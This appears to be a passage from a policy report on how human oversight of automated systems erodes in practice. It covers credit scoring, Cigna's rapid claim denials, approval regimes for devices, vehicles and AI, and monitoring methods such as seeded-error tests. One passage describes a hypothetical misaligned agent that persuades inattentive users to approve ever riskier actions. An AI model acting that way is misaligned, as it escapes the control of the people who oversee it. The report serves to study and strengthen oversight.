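A supplier usually can't see what its customers do with a score, and a rejected applicant knows even less. German courts disagreed about who should bear the consequences of this lack of information. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) presumed that a business that pays for scores relies on them, unless someone shows otherwise. *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), another German ruling, held that the mere possibility that a score influenced a decision isn't enough. In its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025), the Munich appeal court (OLG München) required claimants who wanted to stop the scoring to show that a score had been decisive in their own case.

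*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) explains a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on 21 October 2026 about how a person can show that a business relied heavily on a credit score. The credit agency SCHUFA had sent a man a letter listing a year of scores. The repayment probabilities it had sent to a single bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no explanation for the difference. The court held that a person in his position must show that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that an unfavourable decision about a contract came at around the same time. The court then presumes that the business relied heavily on the score, unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this.

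SCHUFA's side objected that German banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness for themselves. The court answered that this duty does not show how much weight the score has in practice. Similarly, a manual that tells drivers to watch the road arguably does not show how much they rely on the car's automation.

The federal court set aside the lower court's ruling against SCHUFA, partly because some of the ruling's wording was too vague, and sent the case back. It also limited the right to an explanation to people whom a score has disadvantaged. SCHUFA says that one of the man's scores, a "base score" of 20.22%, is for his information only and never goes to third parties. If that is correct, he has no right to have it explained.

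Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption because it ends the "ping-pong" in which the bank referred applicants to SCHUFA and SCHUFA referred them back. But she objects that people can see how the score was calculated only after they have lost the loan or the flat. This delay makes it harder to detect a change in reliance early. A bank could gradually stop looking at anything but the score, and no customer could demand an explanation until it had turned someone down.

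Under the presumption, the supplier has to provide evidence of how a bank uses its scores, even though it can't see how the bank makes decisions. SCHUFA can ask its customers how they decide, or require them by contract to report it. But a bank has little reason to volunteer that it follows the score automatically. A supplier with thousands of customers may be safer treating every score it sends as a decision and preparing an explanation for each.

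Courts elsewhere have applied the same reasoning. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU held in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer was entitled to an explanation clear enough for them to understand and challenge the decision. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has applied the reliance test to profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.

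None of this bans credit scoring. Section 37a of Germany's data protection act, which came into force on 20 November 2026, permits some automated decisions based on scores as an exception to Article 22. In *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), the Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, says that a company still needs a separate legal basis for processing the data. If the company relies on its own legitimate interests, it should also consider the reasoning behind Section 37a's criteria, whether or not the score leads to an automated decision. Some of the protection then applies without anyone having to prove how a bank used the score.

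### Human review at 1.2 seconds a case

A company can keep a person in the workflow and still leave the decision to the software. In many American states, a health insurer's doctor must review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". PxDx compares claims with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. When a claim doesn't match the list, the system marks it for denial and a doctor signs off.

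According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at a time. Former employees said the doctors didn't see patient records.

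Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews come after treatment, so they never prevent anyone from receiving care. It declined to answer further questions.

Insurers can reasonably defend rejecting claims by rule. If a policy excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, opening the patient's file may add nothing, and a full review can cost more than the test. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team built PxDx, argued that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. But this defence supports an automated rule, which would need evidence that the list is right, whereas a doctor's signature suggests that somebody considered the individual patient. In one case, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test as medically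 unnecessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. An independent reviewer read the file seven months later and found the test justified.

Appeals are a weak substitute for review. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If one in ten of the 300,000 denials was wrong, and 5% of those were appealed, appeals could correct at most 1,500 of the 30,000 errors.

Cigna's process gave its doctors nothing to examine, so a system that formally had a human decision-maker worked almost without one from the start. As far as the reporting shows, the doctors didn't become complacent over time. Attention checks wouldn't help, because doctors can't notice facts in files they don't open as part of the process.

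The courts have not decided whether the process was lawful. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members sued in California in 2023, arguing that state rules required a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge let part of the case continue in March 2025. The judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, apparently describing the same order, adds that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. A patient with a denial letter, like a rejected borrower, can't easily tell which process produced the decision.

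In August 2026 both sides were still gathering evidence. Their joint filing in *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026) states that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. It also records an agreement to question Cigna's witnesses only once for both this case and a parallel class action in Connecticut.

### Who is responsible for the combined system

A language model's output can become the decision in much the same way. In 2025 an engineer in the US government's cost-cutting team, DOGE, wrote a program that used language models to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. The newsroom that investigated Cigna reported in June that the program had flagged more than 2,000 contracts and had valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth about $35,000. The reporters found that the department had since cancelled at least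 two dozen of the flagged contracts. The engineer told them that he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output.

Officials may have had other reasons for the cancellations, so we can't conclude that they followed the list blindly. But the example shows how a supplier can lose its contract without anyone taking responsibility for the decision. The company that developed the model can say that it supplied a general tool whose answers need checking. The engineer can say that he supplied a list for officials to review. An official who trusted the list can say that somebody had already analysed the contracts. Each of them may be describing their own part accurately.

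It's easier to say who caused what in the triage example. The software's supplier is responsible for ranking five serious cases as low risk, which it disclosed when the regulator approved the product. The hospital's filing rule caused the four additional missed cases, so the hospital should have shown beforehand that filing was safe. The EU's AI Act similarly passes the provider's duties to a company that changes a system's purpose in certain ways.

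The supplier's position weakens if it knew, or could easily have known, what the hospital was doing. A supplier that advertises fewer cases to read, and provides a connection that lets the records system file them, should expect customers to use it. It would have a stronger case if it had required a clinician to confirm each case before filing, or had asked customers to tell it when they removed that step. Developers of general-purpose models have more difficulty knowing what their customers are doing, because they often see single requests without the workflow around them.

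Responsibility should also depend on who can supply the missing information. SCHUFA has to explain its scores because the bank can't, even though the bank makes the contract. By the same reasoning, the hospital should have to account for who reads the cases, because the software's supplier can't see this. If only the last company in the chain were responsible, it would have to defend a score it doesn't understand, but making only the score's supplier responsible would let the hospital remove readers at no risk to itself.

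## Which changes require a new approval

Most approval rules can require a new review when the product changes, but not when people change how they supervise it. The rules therefore cover updates fairly well and integration partly, but they mostly miss over-reliance, which leaves the product unchanged. The table compares four legal regimes with three untested proposals.

| Regime | What triggers a review | Who has to act | Does a change in user behaviour alone count? |
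|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | The maker, which files a submission or records why none is needed | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification, or a new purpose that makes a system high-risk | The provider, or whoever made the change | Not directly, but the provider must plan for foreseeable misuse |
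| EU and UN vehicle approval | A software update that affects an approved system | The maker, which must go to the approval authority | No, though authorities can act on a serious risk |
| US vehicles | No prior approval; a safety defect leads to a recall | The maker, or the regulator after an investigation | Yes, if the misuse was foreseeable, but the result is a recall |
| Autonomy certificates for agents (proposal) | A change in the agent's specifications or environment | The developer | No |
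| Earned autonomy for robots (proposal) | A missed target for safe operation | The site operator; the level drops automatically | Only if it shows up in the measurements |
| Deployment authorisation (proposal) | Expiry, an incident or a change beyond the approved scope | The certifying body | Only if the reassessment measures it |

### Medical devices in the United States

Many devices reach the American market through a *510(k)*, a submission arguing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. After clearance, the maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, including for the better, and for any major change in intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how makers should apply this test. If the maker's assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect,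 the maker must submit a new 510(k) even if test results are good.

The FDA tells makers to compare each new version with the one it most recently cleared, and to make a new submission once the cumulative effect of the changes is significant. In the earlier example, where six updates each lowered the catch rate by 4 points, the maker would have to compare the sixth version with the cleared one, not with the fifth. But the FDA sets no figure for "significant", and it acknowledges that makers and its own staff have interpreted the word differently. The maker first decides for itself whether to submit. If it decides not to, it keeps its written reasons on file, where an FDA investigator can ask to see them, so nobody outside the company may read them until something has gone wrong.

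The FDA also wants makers to consider whether a change alters a *risk control*, a measure that keeps a hazard from causing harm. Suppose a program calculates a drug dose and a nurse has to confirm it before the pump delivers it. Removing the confirmation would probably require a new submission, because the step protects against serious injury. Tesla needed no such permission when it let drivers turn off the confirmation for lane changes. A software change usually doesn't need FDA review if it only strengthens cybersecurity or only restores the device to its cleared specifications.

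Over-reliance does not require a new approval. When radiologists skip the scans that a sorting tool leaves unflagged, the only relevant change could be to the tool's intended use. American law defines intended use by the intent of the company responsible for the labelling. According to eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), evidence of that intent can include labels, advertising, spoken statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. But a device does not gain a new intended use solely because the company knows that health professionals are using it in an unapproved way.

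According to LexBlog, a legal news site, that knowledge can still help prove a new intended use when other evidence also supports it. A maker that knows radiologists skip unflagged scans, and then advertises shorter reading lists, is in a weaker position than one that only knows. There is good reason not to treat knowledge alone as enough. Doctors often use products in ways the FDA hasn't reviewed, and a maker might otherwise have to stop selling a product because of a use it never promoted. Makers would also have a reason to avoid finding out what their customers do. The drawback is that a maker can learn that supervision has lapsed almost everywhere and still have no duty to submit anything.

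Since December 2022, American law has also allowed makers to get changes authorised in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release the changes without a further submission if it follows the plan, but selling the device after departing from the plan is generally illegal.

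The changes must stay within the device's intended use. In the December 2024 version of this guidance, the FDA illustrated the limit with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change that the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with about the same sensitivity | Predicting that a patient will become unstable |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Use on more models of phone | A version for patients |
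| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity | Also flagging collapsed lungs |

The collapsed-lung function needs a review even though it uses the same images as the original function and is just as accurate. This is the clearest rule against feature creep among the regimes compared here. The FDA also recommends testing each modified version against both the original device and the version before it.

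These tests mainly measure the device, however, and an update can pass them while its users become less careful. Suppose the feeding-tube software misses 10% of misplaced tubes and radiologists find four-fifths of those, so 2% go unnoticed. An update then cuts the software's misses to 2%. If radiologists now trust the software so much that they find none of the tubes it misses, 2% still go unnoticed. The update meets the maker's sensitivity target without helping patients. A maker could add a test of users to its plan, and the FDA could ask for one when it reviews the plan.

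### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern *high-risk* systems, which include many medical devices and much of the software for recruitment and lending. The *provider*, usually the developer, must assess such a system for its *intended purpose* before selling it. This purpose covers the context and conditions of use that the provider gives in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider must also evaluate *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

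The original assessment covers over-reliance, but over-reliance doesn't by itself require a new one. A new assessment is required after a *substantial modification*, which is a change to the system that the provider had not planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. Doctors who check less carefully have not changed the system. But the provider must keep its risk management up to date, and if it redesigns the product in response to evidence of their behaviour, the redesign may be a substantial modification.

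Some software used in a high-risk field is not classed as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that doesn't materially influence decisions because it does one of four limited jobs. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) lists them: performing a narrow procedural task, improving finished human work, detecting patterns in human decisions, and preparing material. Software that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it would qualify. Providers declare the exemption themselves, according to the law firm Freshfields. They must still register the system in an EU database, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms.

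Lawyers seem to disagree about whether human involvement affects how an AI system is classified. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that it has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, while Wilson Sonsini writes that it can indicate that an exemption applies. Both can be right, since a tool that ranks job applicants is recruitment software whether or not a recruiter makes the final choice, but a recruiter reading the CVs is good evidence that a tool for organising them only prepares the decision.

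Suppose recruiters later stop opening the CVs and decide from the fields that the software has extracted. The software now influences decisions in a way the exemption was meant to rule out. The provider could reply that its intention hasn't changed, which is enough to keep American decision-support software exempt. European authorities have stronger grounds to reject that argument, because their exemption also requires that the system not materially influence the outcome, and they can re-examine a provider's claim. It is unclear how far they could rely on recruiters' habits as evidence, and no court has had to decide.

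The Act deals more directly with integration. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, cover systems made of several parts. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a component loses its exemption when it belongs to a larger system, including an agentic one, whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Freshfields adds that only a genuinely separable component with a procedural or preparatory function can stay outside the high-risk class. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by dividing a hiring decision among five small models. The SCHUFA judgment similarly treated a score as a decision because of how banks used it.

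Article 25 determines who is responsible after such a change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* explains that a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another AI system for a high-risk use. A firm that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would take on the provider's duties. The original developer normally has to help the firm by supplying information, unless the developer had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Secure Privacy warns that a disclaimer in the terms of service won't protect a developer whose marketing invites those uses.

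If the supplier's stated purpose for the records system was to rank cases for a clinician to read, the hospital that set it to file 8,000 low-risk cases unread has arguably changed that purpose and become the provider under Article 25. If the hospital had left the settings alone but its clinicians had fallen into the habit of closing low-risk cases without opening them, the same cases would have gone unread, but Article 25 might not apply because nobody would have modified the system.

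None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, such as medical devices, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. An online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the delays as 16 months and 12 months respectively.

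The Act treats older systems more leniently. Outside the public sector, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A provider may therefore prefer to leave an old design alone, even if an update would make it safer. The provider's customers could also supervise the system less every year without bringing it under the Act.

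### Vehicle approval and vehicle defects

The AI Act leaves cars largely to vehicle law. UN Regulation 156 governs software updates to approved vehicle types in the EU and many other countries. The maker must have a certified process for managing updates and renew the certificate at least every three years. For each update, the maker must record whether the update affects an approved system and whether it adds, alters or enables any function that was absent or switched off at approval. If the update affects the approval, the maker must go to the approval authority, which can extend the approval or require a new one.

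Making lane-change confirmations optional would clearly be a candidate for this process, since it changes a function of the approved system. If drivers stop watching the road, the system's functions stay the same, so the maker has no change to record. UN Regulation 171 adds monitoring of driver assistance after approval, and EU authorities can act against an approved vehicle that presents a serious risk. These measures could be used to address over-reliance, but a fall in drivers' attention doesn't automatically reopen the approval.

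American carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need a regulator's permission for an update. NHTSA looks for safety defects afterwards. A maker that finds one must tell the agency within five working days and offer a remedy. This approach protects the public less before release, but takes more account of user behaviour than any of the approval systems. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it concluded that the gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse had apparently played a part.

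NHTSA treated drivers' inattention as evidence about the car and found fault with its design, even though Autopilot had worked much as Tesla intended. In this report's terms, the agency compared the effective level of autonomy with the assured level and held Tesla responsible for the difference.

The approach is slow and its remedy is narrow. Tesla filed its recall 18 months after NHTSA opened the engineering analysis. The recall changed the warnings, but nobody had to show afterwards that drivers were catching enough of the system's errors.

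California instead used advertising law. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge agreed that the marketing was misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV adopted the findings in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing. In February 2026 it announced that it would not suspend the licences because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". The company still asked a court to overturn the findings.

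The case changed the marketing language but not the software. It may help new buyers understand their role, but people who have driven with "Autopilot" for years have learned what to expect by using it. The DMV also didn't have to show that the names made anyone drive less attentively. Even so, the case fills a gap in how the United States classifies driving systems, because a car's SAE level depends only on design intent, whatever the maker calls the feature. By contrast, a medical device's advertising is evidence of its intended use, and the AI Act counts sales material as part of a system's intended purpose.

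### Proposals for agents and robots

AI agents in general have no approval regime comparable to the one for vehicles, though an agent that screens job applicants would fall under the AI Act. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a working agent and an *autonomy case*, an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own tests and then issue a certificate for that level. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's specifications or environment changed, with a quicker procedure for minor updates.

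Feng and colleagues suggest determining an agent's level through an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, it tries again with a user who approves or rejects its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. Its level is determined by the least user involvement it needs to reach that rate. This is a sensible way to measure how much help an agent needs, but the user in the test is there specifically to help, so the result doesn't show how many errors an ordinary user would let through after 50 approvals.

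Over-reliance changes neither the specifications nor the environment, so it would not trigger a renewal. Switching off permission prompts might trigger one, if the certificate counted that setting as part of the specification, but leaving the prompts on and accepting every one would not. Feng and colleagues suggest that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. The agent would then have more autonomy in practice, and its certificate would still be valid.

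Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a scheme for robots that comes closer to tracking actual use. It gives permission to one robot for one kind of task at one site. The permission has a level from A0 (remote control) to A5 (no supervision or limits), and the robot earns it through supervised work. To deliver meals in a care home at level A3, for example, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, and no unresolved incident involving a near miss or an injury. It would also need to follow its safe fallback procedure at least 98% of the time. If the robot later failed the conditions for keeping the permission, the scheme would automatically suspend it and lower the robot by one level.

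The automatic drop is the most useful idea in these proposals, because organisations are often slow to take back autonomy that saves them work. But the intervention rate, like any count of corrected errors, also falls when the supervisor stops paying attention. Suppose a robot needs 0.4 interventions per 100 hours. It fails if its supervisor catches 90% of its errors, which gives a recorded rate of 0.36, but passes if the supervisor catches only 50%, which gives 0.20. The scheme would then grant more autonomy because supervision had lapsed. The rule on incidents offers some protection, but only after a near miss or an injury.

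The thresholds also require little evidence. The permitted rate allows a robot one intervention in its 400 hours, but a robot that needed nearly five times as many on average would still have about a 5% chance of passing. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention. Eide and Holt acknowledge that their figures are proposals that have not been validated empirically, and they work for the company developing the scheme.

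In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes a certificate with an expiry date. It would cover the whole deployment: the model, its data, the actions it can take, how humans supervise it, how it can be shut down and the context of use. A certifying body would score the deployment on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability, and would approve it only if every score reached a minimum. The body could revoke the certificate after a serious incident or a change beyond the approved scope.

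Expiry is the only trigger that forces a review even when nobody has noticed a change. If certificates last a year and supervision lapses at a random point, the next review comes six months later on average. The review would have to observe the supervisors, though, because paperwork stating that a doctor confirms every recommendation stays the same after the doctor has stopped reading them. Saparning's design is also untested, and some of it needs fixing. He defines the risk score as the likelihood and severity of harm, but a deployment passes when its score is *above* the threshold. Unless a higher score means less risk, a more dangerous system would pass more easily.

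### Responsibility for how people use a product

Makers can reasonably object that they don't control their users. A driver who has read the manual, seen the warnings and still picks up a phone has made a choice. If such choices could reopen an approval, a maker couldn't predict how long its product would remain lawful. Careless staff at one hospital could cause a maker to lose approval for its software, and other hospitals that use it carefully might then lose a product that works well for them.

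Makers are expected by law to allow for predictable carelessness. In 1975 a US appeals court considered General Motors pickup trucks whose wheels had failed, in many cases after owners had overloaded the trucks with campers. General Motors blamed the owners. The court held that a vehicle can be defective if significant numbers fail because of reasonably foreseeable owner abuse. NHTSA applied a similar idea to Autopilot, and the AI Act requires providers to evaluate foreseeable misuse before they sell a high-risk system.

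That duty depends on a prediction about users, and experience can prove the prediction wrong. A maker might assume in its safety argument that users catch 90% of errors, then learn from several hospitals that they catch only 50%. If makers are responsible for misuse they should have foreseen, they should also be responsible for misuse they have observed.

This reply has limits, because makers influence some kinds of behaviour much more than others. A carmaker, for example, chooses how its system checks the driver's attention, but a software supplier has no similar say over a clinic's decision to give each doctor two minutes per patient. Lapses across most customers suggest a problem with the design, and the maker should have to deal with them. If the lapses occur at only one site, the likelier cause is staffing or training, which that site's managers control. Article 25 already divides responsibility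 this way for deliberate changes, but not for habits.

The objection is also weaker if a review doesn't imply blame. A fall in the catch rate means that an assumption behind the approval has failed, whoever caused it. The review might lead to stronger checks on users or a lower permitted level of autonomy, or it might change nothing because the system has improved enough to keep the risk within the approved limit. To be fair to makers, the trigger would have to be a pattern across many users, since every product has some careless users. The rule would also have to require makers to measure how well users supervise the system, because a rule that covered only the lapses a maker knew about would reward makers for not looking.

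## How a change of level could be detected in use

A lapse in supervision can prompt a review of a system's approval only if somebody notices it. Companies can look for such lapses through *in-use monitoring*, the collection of data on how an approved system performs and how people use it after release. Much of the data already exists. Cars record where drivers look, hospital software logs how long a scan stays open, and coding agents store every permission a user grants. But companies mostly collect this data for other purposes, and some of the most convenient measures can be misleading.

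### What different signals show

| Signal | Driver assistance | Clinical software | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration: what the system can do without a person | Hands-free mode, lane changes without confirmation | Automatic filing of low-risk cases | Permissions, tools, automatic approval |
| Behaviour: what the person does | Glances, responses to warnings, braking | Time per case, records opened, advice changed | Review time, edits, interruptions |
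| Outcomes: what gets through | Crashes, traffic violations | Missed diagnoses, successful appeals | Deleted data, reversed code changes |

Configuration is the easiest to monitor, because a program can check it every day and record when it changed. If a hospital sets its records system to file 8,000 cases unread, the setting shows that the catch rate for those cases is zero, without anyone having to wait for a missed diagnosis. But configuration only puts an upper limit on supervision. It can reveal integration and many updates but little about over-reliance, since a reviewer who could refuse a request may not be reading it.

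Behaviour is closer to what the assurance assumed, but it can disprove supervision more easily than it can prove it. Cigna's doctors can't have weighed a patient's case in 1.2 seconds, so a log of review times would have been enough to reveal the problem. But a case that stays open for a minute may have been read carefully or left on the screen during a phone call. Cameras in cars have the same limit. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rules for driver assistance, states that driver monitoring can't yet directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged in driving.

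People also change their behaviour once they know it is being judged. If a clinic requires at least 30 seconds per case, staff can open a case and wait, as Autopilot drivers learned to nudge the wheel. This is one reason to use such figures to check the approval rather than to rate individual employees. Staff then have less to gain from gaming them and less reason to object to the monitoring as surveillance.

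Tracking outcomes measures harm directly, but it detects a change late. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that a system errs once in 1,000 outputs and its supervisors' catch rate falls from 90% to 50%. A regulator sets an alarm to go off at four harmful errors in 10,000 outputs. While supervisors still catch 90% of errors, chance alone sets off the alarm about 2% of the time. Once they catch only 50%, it goes off about 73% of the time, but the system does harm five times on average over those 10,000 outputs. Even this detection rate assumes that someone reports every harmful error.

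### Why approval rates mislead

Any product with an "approve" button can record its approval rate, the share of outputs that reviewers accept. This rate alone gives almost no information about how well they review. Suppose two companies each review 10,000 outputs, and no reviewer rejects a correct one.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| System's error rate | 5% | 0.56% |
| Reviewers' catch rate | 10% | 90% |
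| Errors made | 500 | 56 |
| Outputs rejected | 50 | 50 |
| Outputs approved | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Errors missed | 450 (4.5% of outputs) | about 6 (0.06% of outputs) |

Both companies approve 99.5% of outputs, but Company A lets through about 80 times as many errors. The rejection rate is the error rate multiplied by the catch rate, p × c, and many different pairs of numbers have the same product. If *q* is the rejection rate, the share of outputs with a missed error is

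q(1 − c) / c.

If reviewers reject 0.5% of a system's outputs, and every rejected output is an error, the errors they miss amount to 0.06% of outputs if they catch 90% of errors, 0.5% if they catch half and 4.5% if they catch a tenth. The approval rate is therefore useful only if someone has separately measured the share of errors that reviewers catch.

Trends are just as ambiguous. Anthropic has published two figures for the share of permission prompts that users accept in Claude Code, first 93% and later 97%. If the company counted both in the same way, the refusal rate more than halved. Claude may have proposed fewer bad actions, users may have read fewer prompts, or both. Real reviewers also reject some correct outputs, and how often they do so is a third unknown.

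A second, careful reviewer can measure the catch rate by rechecking a random sample of approved outputs. This works well at Company A, where a sample of 200 would contain about nine missed errors. It works badly when errors are rare. If five in 10,000 approved outputs are harmful, a sample of 1,000 has only a 39% chance of containing at least one.

### Planting known errors

In a *seeded-error test*, the tester places known errors in the normal workflow and counts how many the supervisor catches. The tester knows where each error is, so the result doesn't depend on how often the system itself goes wrong.

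Airport security has used such a test for more than 20 years. In Threat Image Projection, software in the X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag, or shows an image of an entire bag that isn't there. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat. The machine then displays a message that the image was artificial, or that they missed one. The psychologists Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined data from these tests in 2005 and advised collecting many results before judging an individual screener. They also recommended a large library of representative threats, because some are much harder to recognise than others.

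The number of seeded errors determines what a test can detect. Suppose a test includes 50 seeded errors and raises an alarm if the reviewer misses 10 or more.

| Reviewer's true catch rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 90% (assured) | 2.5% |
| 85% | 21% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 70% | 96% |

This test reliably detects a large drop in the share of errors caught, but it detects a drop to 80%, which doubles the risk, only slightly more than half the time. With 200 seeded errors and an alarm at 29 misses, the chance of detecting a drop to 80% is about 98%, and the chance of a false alarm at the assured rate is about 3%. A team of 20 could share the work at ten errors each, but the combined result can hide one reviewer's failure. If one reviewer catches nothing and the other 19 catch 90%, the team's rate falls only to 85.5%.

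False alarms also add up. A reviewer who still catches 90% of errors and takes the 50-error test every month has about a 26% chance of at least one alarm in a year, so it makes sense to follow a first alarm with a second test. That reviewer has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of failing both tests in any given pair, compared with 92% for a reviewer who catches only 70% of errors.

Testing reviewers by seeding errors into the outputs they check changes the performance being measured. A reviewer who checks 20 outputs a day, one of them seeded, sees an error in about 1 in 20 outputs instead of the natural rate of 1 in 1,000. People catch a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so the test probably overstates the share of errors the reviewer normally catches. Seeding errors at the natural rate would avoid this, but one reviewer would need about ten years to see 50 of them.

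There are two ways around this. One is to keep seeding errors indefinitely, as airports do. The improved catch rate is then real, but only while the seeding continues, so the assurance has to include seeding as a permanent part of the system. The other is to give many people one seeded error each. Anthropic's experiment did this with 1,053 testers and a single dangerous command, a sample large enough to measure the 13.6% refusal rate to within about two percentage points. A maker could repeat such a test with consenting users after every major update. It wouldn't identify the careless users, but an approval depends mainly on how users perform as a group.

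Seeded errors must not be able to do harm. In airport tests, the gun is only an image on the screener's display. An agent's harness can display a dangerous command and refuse to run it even if the user approves it. A hospital can insert old cases with known outcomes under invented names, then remove them before anyone books treatment. Altering the advice about a real patient is much riskier, since a doctor might act on it before the tester steps in. Making a car err on a public road to see whether its driver is watching would be irresponsible, so such tests need simulators or closed tracks.

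The errors in the test also have to resemble those the system makes. In the earlier example, a maker fixed every glaring error, and a supervisor who had caught 90% of errors then caught only half of the subtle ones that remained. A test that still contained the glaring errors would still give that supervisor a score of 90%. Testers need to update the test whenever the system changes. Past incidents are a good source of errors, but they include only those that somebody eventually found.

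Reviewers can learn to recognise the test, too. An added image may have an odd edge, an invented patient may have no medical history, and reviewers may tell each other which items are tests. A reviewer who recognises 80% of the seeded errors as tests, and catches half of all other errors, scores 90% while missing half of the real errors. Testers can check for this by comparing how often reviewers catch old and new items. If reviewers catch 95% of the items in use for a year and 60% of those added last week, they have probably learned the old ones.

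### Inspecting the design

Other methods assess the system instead of its supervisor. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Peter Cihon, Merlin Stein and colleagues proposed scoring an agent's autonomy by reading its code, without running it. An inspector examines the orchestration code, which connects the model to its tools and users, and rates how much impact the agent can have and how much oversight it receives. They demonstrated the method on AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. An inspector can read the AutoGen setting that determines whether an agent asks for human input at every turn, only before it finishes, or never.

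Code inspection is easy and safe enough to repeat for every release. If six small updates each remove a confirmation or add a tool, comparing the latest version's score with the approved version's would show the total change. But inspection can't show whether users read each confirmation request or accept it by reflex, because the code is the same either way. The inspector may also miss anything a customer later connects to the agent, because that connection is in someone else's code.

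The assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose runs the agent and measures how much help it needs, while level drift depends on how much help it gets. Comparing the two can still be informative. If an agent needs an approver to reach the required success rate, but logs show that its users typically approve requests within half a second, the agent is working with less help than the evaluation found necessary. If a later version succeeds without help, its developer has some evidence for raising the assured level. Evaluation can help establish what the design requires of people, but only data from ordinary use can show whether people do it.

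### Tesla's system on Dutch roads

Driver assistance has the most developed monitoring regime in operation. The introduction to UN Regulation 171 describes level drift almost exactly, warning that a better system may "decrease the driver's level of supervision over time". In the original version of the regulation, UNECE requires makers to report in two ways.

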